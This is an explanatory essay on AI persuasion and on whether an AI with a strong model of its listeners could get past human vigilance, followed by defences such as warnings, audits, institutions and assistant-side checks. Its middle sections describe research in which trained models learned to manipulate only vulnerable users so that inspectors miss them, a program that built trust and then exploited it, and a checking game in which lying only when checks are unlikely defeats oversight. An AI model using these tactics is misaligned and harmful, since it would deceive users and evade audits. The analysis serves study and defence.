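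A message's effect on an electorate depends on how many voters give it their attention, as well as on how far it moves each of them. Suppose 2% of the voters a campaign wants to influence stay for a conversation that moves them 13 points. The average shift across all those voters is 0.26 points. An advertisement that half of them watch, and that moves each viewer by only 0.5 points, produces about the same average shift, 0.25 points, even though the conversation moves each person it reaches 26 times as far.

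Cost estimates suggest that AI has a useful but limited advantage in persuading voters. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the expense of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A campaign that switched to chatbots could persuade between a third more voters and about twice as many for the same money. That could decide a close election, but only if the effect lasted until people voted.

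None of these experiments shows how much AI has already changed opinions in ordinary life. Most measure the effect of one or a few conversations between a model and recruited participants. A company whose chatbot people already use every day doesn't have to recruit anyone, and it can return to a subject before the effect of the last conversation has faded. Researchers have not yet tested whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

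## Could a superhuman model of the listener defeat vigilance?

The language models in these experiments persuaded people mostly by making a lot of claims, not by working out what each person would fall for. Future systems might do both. A listener model is whatever a speaker uses to predict how a particular audience will respond. People's listener models are rough, but a machine might one day have one good enough to tell it what a listener would believe and what he would check. The argument that such a machine could get past vigilance has five premises:

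1. Listeners' filters respond to cues of truth, not to truth itself.
2. A speaker can predict those responses.
3. Some message will pass the filters and make the listener believe the falsehood.
4. The speaker can find that message without giving itself away by failed attempts.
5. The listener can't adapt, or verify the claim, in time.

The argument fails if any of these five premises is false. Even if each had an 80% chance of holding in a given case, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time. But a machine that talks to millions of people could look for the cases in which all of them hold.

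### What the filters respond to

A listener usually can't observe whether a claim is true, so he relies on signs that tend to go with truth, such as whether the claim fits his beliefs and whether the speaker has been right before. A false claim can show all of these signs. He can verify some claims from the message alone, such as that 391 is 17 times 23, but few important claims are like that.

Explanations are another such cue. *When AI Persuades* (2026) considers an attacker who pairs a wrong AI recommendation with a misleading explanation, and measures how often people still trust the recommendation. The attacker only has to make people rely on the system when they shouldn't, and can do this without making it less accurate.

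### Predicting people in general

One of the most ambitious attempts to predict human behaviour is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They took an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, and trained it further on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. They then tested it on participants whose choices they had held back. Centaur typically gave the choice a person actually made a probability of 64%, compared with 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks and 56% for Llama without the extra training. (These are geometric averages, worked out from the published scores.)

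Centaur also beat both when the researchers changed the story around a task or added a third option. It did less well on logical reasoning, which was not in its training data. Of these tasks, logical reasoning is the closest to evaluating an argument. Centaur typically gave people's actual answers a probability of 19%, compared with 15% for Llama. The questions came from an American law school admission test. If they had that test's usual five options, giving every option the same probability would have put each at 20%.

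Critics doubt that Centaur understands the tasks. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed Centaur's instructions to test whether it was relying on superficial statistical patterns, and they argue that it has a fundamental problem understanding instructions. But they tested only four tasks, and Live Science points out that they did not address Centaur's success in new scenarios. According to O'Grady (2025), other critics object that Centaur can recall far more digits and react faster than any human. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

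That last criticism matters more to psychologists than to listeners, because a deceiver only needs to predict what people will do, not explain it. Human errors are especially useful to a deceiver, and Centaur reproduces some of them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that Centaur matches how widely people vary in using the worse of two strategies in a planning task, although it has no explicit mechanism for the better one.

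A model's reliance on superficial patterns would be a bigger problem for a deceiver. Such patterns may hold for ordinary messages but fail for the unusual ones that a speaker searching for a weakness will try. Centaur's training covers tasks such as remembering items and learning which option gives the largest reward, so its success doesn't show that it could predict whom people will believe.

### Predicting one listener

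To steer a particular person, a speaker may need to find out what he knows and wants. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, tested this with a game called MindGames. A persuader wants a target to choose one of three policy proposals, and can reveal true facts about the proposals but can't lie. The target is missing four facts. Two of them would lead it to choose the persuader's proposal, but all four would lead it to choose another, so the persuader has to mislead by choosing which facts to reveal.

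The target in this study was a simple program that answered questions about its knowledge and values but volunteered nothing. When persuaders could see this information from the start, OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded 78% of the time and people 22%. When they had to ask for it, people succeeded 29% of the time and o1-preview did no better than chance, mainly because it seldom asked. When the format made it choose on each turn between asking and revealing, o1-preview won 80% of games, though only 20 were played. Its earlier failure may therefore have been due more to a tendency not to ask than to a lack of ability.

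*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the game with a later model, o3, and with human targets. Some of these people played a role with values the researchers had assigned, and others chose according to their own values. The table shows how often each persuader succeeded.

| Target | Human persuader, target's mind hidden | o3, hidden | Human persuader, target's mind revealed | o3, revealed |
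|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| Person with assigned values | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| Person with own values | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

Against real people, o3 succeeded without finding out much about them. It asked the people in the last row fewer than one question per game about what they knew or wanted, and gave them about five facts. This fits the persuasion experiments in which making more claims persuaded more people. Moore and colleagues also mention debate experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which a language model was more persuasive than human opponents, but argue that open-ended debates can't show whether a model is responding to its opponent's mind, since it may just know good arguments.

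The 94% suggests what a better listener model could add, but it comes from only 18 games, after the researchers excluded more than half of the games in that experiment. With looser exclusions, o3 still beat human persuaders when it was shown the target's mental state, but the benefit of this information was no longer statistically significant. Personal information also added less than half a point in the *Levers* experiments. Such information may matter more in MindGames because two particular facts decide the outcome, whereas a political argument can succeed in many ways. Both o1-preview and o3 are old models, so their failure to ask questions is weak evidence about current ones.

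### Why a speaker needs the listener to be wrong about it

Suppose an argument for a true claim has a 20% chance of seeming compelling to a particular listener, and an argument for a false claim has a 1% chance. If a speaker offers the first argument that comes to mind and the listener finds it compelling, the listener should multiply the odds that the claim is true by 20. If he initially thought the claim was 50% likely to be true, he should now think it is about 95% likely.

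A speaker with an accurate model of the listener can write 300 arguments, test them all on the model and send only the best. If each argument for a false claim has an independent 1% chance of seeming compelling to the listener, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. For a true claim, it is practically certain that at least one will. A compelling argument from this speaker is therefore almost no evidence for the claim, and a listener who was 50% confident in the claim should move only to 51%. If he moves to 95%, he has judged the argument as he usually does, but he is wrong about how the speaker chose it.

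In general, a listener who reasons correctly and knows the speaker's strategy can't be misled on average, because his posterior beliefs must average to his prior. However well a speaker predicts a listener who reasons correctly, it can mislead him systematically only by exploiting errors in his model of the speaker. But even without such errors, the speaker can steer what he does, as the prosecutor steers the judge.

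The limit protects listeners less than it may seem to. A listener who knows that a speaker can make anything sound compelling is safe from being misled, but he learns nothing from the speaker's true arguments. He also may not know which kind of speaker he is dealing with. Suppose 99 advisers in 100 are honest and one is a perfect deceiver who seems just like the rest. The listener is right to be 99% confident in what an adviser tells him, and across all advisers he isn't misled on average, but the deceiver still fools him every time they meet.

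The speaker also needs a falsehood that some message could make the listener believe. No message is likely to convince a sober adult that he has three arms. A convincing message is more likely to exist when the listener knows little about the subject.

### Practising on a model

A speaker that tested its lies on real people would fail many times, and some of those people would warn others. It could avoid this by practising on a model of its listeners. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, showed that this can work in simple games. They trained a small neural network to imitate people's choices, trained a second program to steer the network's choices, and only then tried the second program on people.

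In one game, people made 100 choices between two squares, looking for rewards. The program was designed to make them prefer one square, the target, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each, so neither was better overall. It placed rewards on the target when it predicted that a person would choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when it predicted that the person would not choose that square. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time.

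In another game, people could invest money with the program over ten rounds. The experimenters tripled each investment, and the program decided how much to pay back. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained it to earn as much as possible, it made large repayments at first, then cut them sharply and paid nothing in the last round. It had practised on an imitation of human investors and learned to build trust and then exploit it.

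A third program worked without seeing any individual's responses. People had to press a key when they saw one shape and hold back when they saw another. The program chose only the order of the shapes, and it raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 trials.

Steering worked better with a more accurate model of the decision-maker. In the game with two squares, a program trained to steer a standard learning algorithm reached 58% against the imitation of people. A program trained on that imitation reached 76% against it and 70% against real people. In simulations reported in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, the right model produced a bias of 64%. A wrong model produced 53%, slightly less than the 55% from a simple schedule based on no quantitative model.

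A good general assumption about people can also work as well as a detailed model of them. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the algorithm that won a competition among researchers to bias 3,521 people in the game with two squares. Its designers wrote it by hand, assuming that people like regularity. It gave rewards on the target square in an easy-to-follow pattern, and interrupted the pattern whenever someone tried the other square. People chose the target about 70% of the time, much as they had with the learned program. Similarly, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 233 people in which a chatbot with a simple manipulative aim could sway them as effectively as one that used established psychological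 strategies.

*Learning to Lie*, a 2025 study, suggests the opposite. An AI assistant helped teams of people for ten rounds and then worked against them for fifteen. It did more damage when it used a model learned from data than when it used a hand-built psychological model, whose effect was not statistically significant. The study had only 25 teams, so the comparison is rough.

Most of these experiments measure people's choices rather than their beliefs. In the game with two squares, participants didn't know that anyone was trying to influence them, so they had little reason to be vigilant. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) studies something closer to communication. The researchers modelled how people respond to an AI's recommendations and explanations, then altered the explanations to steer them. They could use the same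 model to improve people's decisions on most tasks or to make those decisions more biased against a protected group, and people often noticed nothing odd about the explanations.

Practicing deception on a model of the listener could take little time or computing power. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents designed experiments, ran them on Centaur instead of people, and developed theories that they then checked against ten human experiments. The whole run took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. A deceiver could test messages on simulated listeners in the same way, and no real listener would see the failures.

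A trick that works on a model of the listener may not work on the listener. Researchers can make small changes to an image that cause recognition software to mislabel it. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found that such changes also biased people who saw the images briefly. In one test, the bias was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that these changes affect machines far more than people. Dezfouli and colleagues describe a related risk, that an adversary will push its model into situations unlike those in the original data, where the model predicts human behaviour poorly. A speaker that searches harder for weaknesses is therefore more likely to find ones that the listener doesn't share with the model.

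### Deceiving only the easiest targets

A speaker can also avoid failed attempts by choosing whom to deceive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to get good ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Nobody had told the models to do this, but manipulating those users earned better ratings, which the training rewarded.

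An inspector who read conversations with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of missing every vulnerable user. The model would have treated the other users well, so they couldn't warn the vulnerable ones either. Real people may give less obvious signs of vulnerability than simulated users do, so a model might find vulnerable people harder to identify.

### A checking game

Suppose a lie gains the speaker 1 if the listener doesn't check it and costs it 9 if he does, while the truth gains it nothing. The listener checks 20% of messages. If he picks them at random, a lie brings the speaker on average

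0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1

so it does better to tell the truth. If it can foresee which messages he will check, it tells the truth in those and lies in the rest, and gains 0.8 per message. The listener checks just as often as before, but his checks no longer deter anything.

The checks also mislead the listener by making the speaker look honest. After 100 messages he has made 20 checks and found no lies, although the other 80 messages were false, because the speaker foresaw which ones he would check. If he had chosen the 20 at random, finding no lies would have been strong evidence of honesty, since there would be only about a 5% chance of that result if even 14% of the messages were lies.

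A speaker can get past random checking without predicting the listener perfectly. If an unchecked lie gains the speaker 1 and a checked lie loses it 9, random checking deters lies only if the listener checks more than 10% of messages. The speaker therefore only needs to find messages that the listener is less likely to check than that. Suppose the listener checks 35% of messages when he is fresh and 5% when he is tired, and is tired half the time. He checks 20% on average, which is enough to deter a speaker that can't tell when he is tired. A speaker that can tell, and lies only when he is tired, gains an average of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 per lie.

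People's checks seem to follow patterns. *Cyber Security* reports an experiment in which people defended a simulated computer network. A model fitted to their decisions suggested that they relied too heavily on recent and frequent events. A listener like that might check carefully after catching a lie and then relax, and a speaker could learn to expect this. But if the listener rolls a fair die to choose which messages to check, and the speaker can't see the result before speaking, no model of his mind will let the speaker predict which ones he will choose.

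Even random checks deter lying only if they can detect lies. If the listener checks 20% of messages at random but catches only half of the lies he checks, the speaker does no worse by lying than by telling the truth.

### Filters that evolved for human deceivers

Whether listeners could adapt in time depends partly on what their vigilance evolved to guard against. In what biologists call evolutionary mismatch, a trait that evolved under one set of conditions does badly in new ones, as a taste for sugar does where sugar is plentiful. If vigilance evolved against human deceivers, it may rely on deceivers having human limits. Guilt, mental effort and the risk to their reputation hold human liars back, and they can't rehearse a conversation thousands of times. A machine may have none of these limits, so details and effort that used to be signs of sincerity may be weak evidence of it.

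Defenders of vigilance can reply that its filters apply to any speaker. A listener can check a claim against his beliefs no matter who makes it, and he can learn that a new kind of source is unreliable. For example, people learned to infer the opposite of what a misleading news station reported, but only when they found out the right answers.

The mismatch argument therefore seems strongest for judgments about a source's sincerity and weakest for claims that listeners know a lot about. The reply is strongest where listeners soon find out what was true, but a patient deceiver can keep the truth from them until it has what it wants.

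People also find it harder to learn to defend against an opponent who adapts. *Security under Uncertainty* found that people defending against simulated attackers made better decisions when the attackers acted randomly than when they adapted to the defender. A machine that updated its model of the listener after each conversation would be an adaptive attacker, though the experiment tested attacks in a game, not deceptive messages.

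A listener may not need to understand the speaker to verify a claim. If a caller tells a man that his bank account is under attack, the man can phone the bank on a number he already has. The caller's model of him doesn't change what the bank will say, however good it is. The caller's best hope is to persuade him that he has no time to phone. So the premise that listeners can't verify a claim in time is most plausible when a decision is urgent or a claim has no independent source, and it is often false when the decision can wait a week.

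### Machines without models of people

Developers could try to prevent the problem by building systems that don't model people. In the 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant gave reasons to be cautious about advanced AI designs that rely on human models. They wanted researchers to put more effort into designs that work well without such models, alongside designs that use them. A system with no model of the listener could still say false things, but it couldn't tailor them to get past a particular person's checks.

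Kumar and Garrabrant define human models broadly enough to include systems that learn what people value from their behaviour or approval, as well as systems that imitate people. Training on user ratings would count, and through such training Williams and Carroll's models learned which users they could manipulate.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that human models seem hard to avoid. Avoiding them has probably become harder since 2019, because developers now build most general-purpose systems on language models, which learn from human writing. Turning Llama into Centaur added only 0.15% to its parameters and took about five days on one graphics processor. Leaving people out of the final stage of training may therefore not keep a system from modeling them, since it may already have learned much of what it needs to predict them.

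## How listeners and institutions can adapt

If developers can't keep AI systems from learning to predict people, listeners will have to change how they respond. People can adapt within a lifetime, by learning about a new kind of deception, building tools to detect it or making rules against it, whereas dogs that faced bluffing rivals could adapt only by evolving over many generations. But speakers adapt too, and a developer can retrain an AI system in days, so a defence is much more useful if it still works against a speaker who knows about it.

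### A warning before the conversation

The simplest defence is to warn people that a chatbot may be used to influence them. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested this in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their opinion on a political topic, talked to a language model that usually argued against that opinion, and gave their opinion again. Some first read a short warning that people can prompt these models to persuade or manipulate, and that a model may present information selectively.

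Without the warning, opinions moved an average of 8.4 points out of 100 towards the model's side. The warning reduced the shift by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. In the second experiment, the researchers also told some participants which side the model would take, which made no significant difference. Participants could probably work out the model's side from its first reply.

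The warning contained no facts about the topic and no counterarguments, so participants who resisted must have used knowledge and judgement they already had. Apparently people have some vigilance that they don't normally use with a chatbot. This fits Levine's and Michaelian's view that people believe by default until something makes them suspicious. Sperber and his co-authors could reply that participants were already slightly vigilant and the warning made them more so, just as pedestrians on a crowded street pay closer attention when they see a drunk.

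The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and some participants may have reported smaller changes because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The experiments also can't show whether the warning made people more discerning or only more resistant. The model argued one side of questions with reasonable arguments on both, so nobody was clearly right or wrong to change their mind. People who gave half as much weight to everything a chatbot told them would have produced the same result. General trust in AI barely fell, but that doesn't show whether people would resist a bad argument more than a sound one.

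A longer lesson also seems to have made people harder to persuade in general. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave people a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which they played a language model in training. Among 274 participants, it reduced the odds that a chatbot would persuade them by 42%. Someone with a 50% chance of being persuaded would have a 37% chance after the tutorial. But the tutorial made people less likely to be persuaded by a real charity's appeal and by hotel recommendations, as well as by a chatbot that asked for money without stating a purpose. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like general resistance.

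### The cost of too much suspicion

Discernment is the ability to tell true claims from false ones. A simple measure is how much more people believe true claims than false ones. Suppose a listener believes 80% of the true claims he hears and 40% of the false ones, a gap of 40 percentage points. After a course on misinformation, he believes 60% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. He falls for half as many falsehoods, but the gap is still 40 points, so the course has made him more suspicious without making him more discerning.

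Whether the course makes him better off depends on how honest the people around him are. Suppose again that he gains 1 from believing a true claim and loses 4 from believing a false one. The course then reduces his gain by 0.2 for each true claim he hears and his loss by 0.8 for each false one, so he is better off only if fewer than 80% of the claims are true. A course that reduced his belief in false claims and left his belief in true ones at 80% would help him wherever he heard any false claims.

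Much of the research on training concerns inoculation. According to *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory*, showing people a weakened form of a persuasive attack, often after warning them that someone will challenge their views, prepares them to resist the real thing. The online game *Bad News* does this by teaching players the techniques of misinformation. *Re-examining the bad news game* reports that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed all the available data on the game and found that, in all but two cases, it made people more likely to call headlines false but no better at telling false headlines from true ones.

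Other evidence is mixed. A 2026 meta-analysis found that inoculation improved discrimination, but *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation* (Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2025) raises serious doubts about an earlier, widely cited meta-analysis. People may also fail to use what they learn. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) notes that inoculated people recognise manipulative techniques better when researchers ask them to, but they may not notice those techniques while scrolling.

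Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) report a more promising result in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They used a language model to classify persuasion tactics, such as appeals to fear or borrowed authority, in 214,646 fact-checked claims. They then taught people which tactics are common and which tend to occur together, and reminded them that a persuasive claim isn't necessarily false. In an experiment, 749 Americans rated how believable claims were on a scale from 1 to 7.

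The lesson barely changed belief in true claims, which stayed at about 5.1. On average, the gap in belief between true and false claims grew by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. The gap grew by 0.42 points for claims on unfamiliar topics and hardly at all for familiar ones. Listeners most need help with unfamiliar topics, because plausibility checking works badly when they have few beliefs to check a claim against. But the effect on unfamiliar claims is small and imprecise, and more people dropped out of the lesson than out of the comparison groups.

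The reminder that persuasion isn't proof of falsehood may be important. When Guo and colleagues gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the list of tactics without the reminder, the gap between its ratings of true and false claims halved from 0.88 to 0.44, because it rated true claims as less believable and false ones about the same as before. With the reminder, the gap rose to 1.96.

The researchers also gave the list of tactics to an attacker, a language model that wrote 2,000 false claims. The list made its claims more believable to simulated readers, but teaching the readers the same list more than cancelled the gain. The attacker was using the tactics that the readers had learned to notice, so this doesn't show that the lesson would work against a speaker who knew about it and avoided those tactics. Training people to spot fake images has a similar weakness. *Designing Effective Digital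 Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports that brief tips about specific visual flaws improved detection without making people distrust real images, but those tips will stop working when image generators stop producing those flaws.

Training also has to reach people, and its effects have to last. *Inoculation hesitancy* (Johnson and Madsen, 2024) found that participants thought they were better than average at detecting misinformation and that other people would benefit more from inoculation. Correcting people's beliefs one at a time doesn't seem to be a substitute for training. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) found that conversations with AI don't leave people with a lasting ability to recognize misinformation.

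### Checks that a listener can't make alone

Institutions can do some of the checking that individuals can't. For example, a patient can't judge a surgeon's competence, so more qualified surgeons assess it and publish the result. A surgeon who claims a qualification she doesn't have faces penalties. Sperber and colleagues describe certification, courts and scientific review as organised forms of epistemic vigilance. The table lists several safeguards and the attack each one addresses.

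| Safeguard | Attack it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation systems | Cheating one listener after another | A deceiver can earn a good name first, or start again under a new one |
| Courts | Misleading by selecting true evidence | The other side needs the means to find what is missing |
| Peer review | Arguments too technical for most listeners | Reviewers usually take the data on trust |
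| Competing sources | One speaker controlling what listeners learn | The sources may share an interest or copy each other |
| Independent verification | Invented facts | Some claims have no independent source |
| Unpredictable audits | Behaving well only when someone is checking | Auditors must recognise deception when they see it |

A car seller who is asked about the car's problems can evade the question by praising how smoothly it drives, but this would be harder in court. The buyer's lawyer could repeat the question, demand the repair records and call the mechanic as a witness. This works because someone with an interest in the missing facts has the power to get them, and it would still work if the seller knew the procedure well.

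Peer reviewers should judge a paper only by its content, but Sperber and colleagues note that the authors' reputation too often influences them. Some journals hide the authors' names for this reason.

Competing sources help only if they are independent. Ten newspapers that repeat one press release provide no more evidence than one source, and a listener who reads all ten may not notice. Repetition also introduces errors. If each person in a chain passes a story on correctly 90% of the time, it has a 59% chance of surviving five retellings intact. Machines make independence easier to fake, because one operator can use them to run a thousand accounts that seem to be separate witnesses.

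Audits can catch deception that no single user would notice. If a chatbot manipulates only the most vulnerable 2% of its users, an auditor who reads 50 random conversations may well miss every case, but one who reads 500 has about a 1 in 24,000 chance of missing them all. If the auditor picks real conversations at random after they have taken place, the chatbot can't foresee which ones the auditor will read, so predicting people doesn't help it as it did in the checking game. There is also no separate test in which it could behave differently. But the auditor needs access to private conversations, which users may not want to give, and a palter can look harmless to someone who doesn't know the missing facts.

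Auditors could also enforce rules about what a chatbot says. For example, GPT-4o was much less able to promote conspiracy theories when it was instructed to say only true things. A patient deceiver could still do harm despite these safeguards, so listeners would still need to limit how much they entrust to any one speaker.

### AI assistants as filters

A person can't check 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation, but an AI assistant might be able to. The assistant would also have to be vigilant, though, and current models often aren't. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, tasks such as choosing the best online listing while avoiding a scam. Another model offered them advice that was either helpful or designed to mislead. The table shows how often the six models succeeded.

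| Condition | With misleading advice | With good advice |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 31% | 91% |
| Warned that the advice might be manipulative | 49% | 76% |
| Advice judged separately | 67% | 74% |

Without any advice, the models succeeded 71% of the time, so misleading advice lowered their success rate by 40 percentage points. When the researchers asked the models to rate the recommended actions from −1 to 1, misleading recommendations averaged −0.47 and good ones 0.54. The models could therefore recognise misleading advice but weren't using that ability, like the people who resisted a chatbot only after a warning.

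The method in the last row of the table uses three queries. The first extracts the action that the adviser recommends. The second leaves out the adviser's message and rates only that action, which keeps the persuasive wording out of the judgment. The third chooses an action without any advice. A formula then combines the answers, giving the adviser less weight after bad recommendations. A person could do something similar by writing down what a salesman wants him to do and thinking about it the next day.

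This protected the models well but took away most of the benefit of good advice, leaving them about as successful as they would have been with no adviser. By these averages, ignoring all advice works best if fewer than about 61% of advisers are helpful, and following it without a safeguard works best if more than about 68% are. The separate judgement works best only between those figures, and an experiment with 24 tasks is too small to establish such a narrow range.

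An assistant also has to handle pressure from its own user, who may be repeating a deceiver's claims. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) had simulated users challenge seven models' answers, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. Two versions of GPT-6 gave in to a wrong user at most 25% of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B, a much older model, gave in at least 96% of the time. Forceful wording made little difference. Citing a textbook that the model couldn't look up made five of the seven models more likely to give in. It also made four models, not all of them among those five, worse at telling right users from wrong ones.

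Telling models to change an answer only for good evidence mostly made them change their answers less often, whether the user was right or wrong. When the user claimed to be an authority, the instruction reduced how often Llama accepted a wrong answer from 97% to 11%, but also reduced how often it accepted a correct one from 99% to 38%.

A check from outside the conversation worked much better. In a second study by Basta and colleagues, the models acted as customer-service agents who were allowed to change an account only if the system confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven, including Llama, never broke this rule under pressure, and they carried out at least 98% of legitimate requests. They didn't have to judge whether the user sounded honest, because the system showed whether he had passed the check.

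Even a vigilant assistant creates a new problem, because its user has to trust it. It is another speaker and can mislead by choosing what to pass on. Its developer may have a commercial interest in what users believe. A deceiver can also attack the assistant instead of the listener. If he can get a copy, he can test messages on it until one gets through, and that message may work on everyone who uses the same assistant. Using assistants from different companies would make such an attack harder, unless they share weaknesses.

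Listeners depend less on an assistant's honesty if they ask it for things they can check. Someone buying a used car, for example, can ask the assistant to find the repair records and then phone the garage to confirm them, rather than ask it whether to believe the seller.
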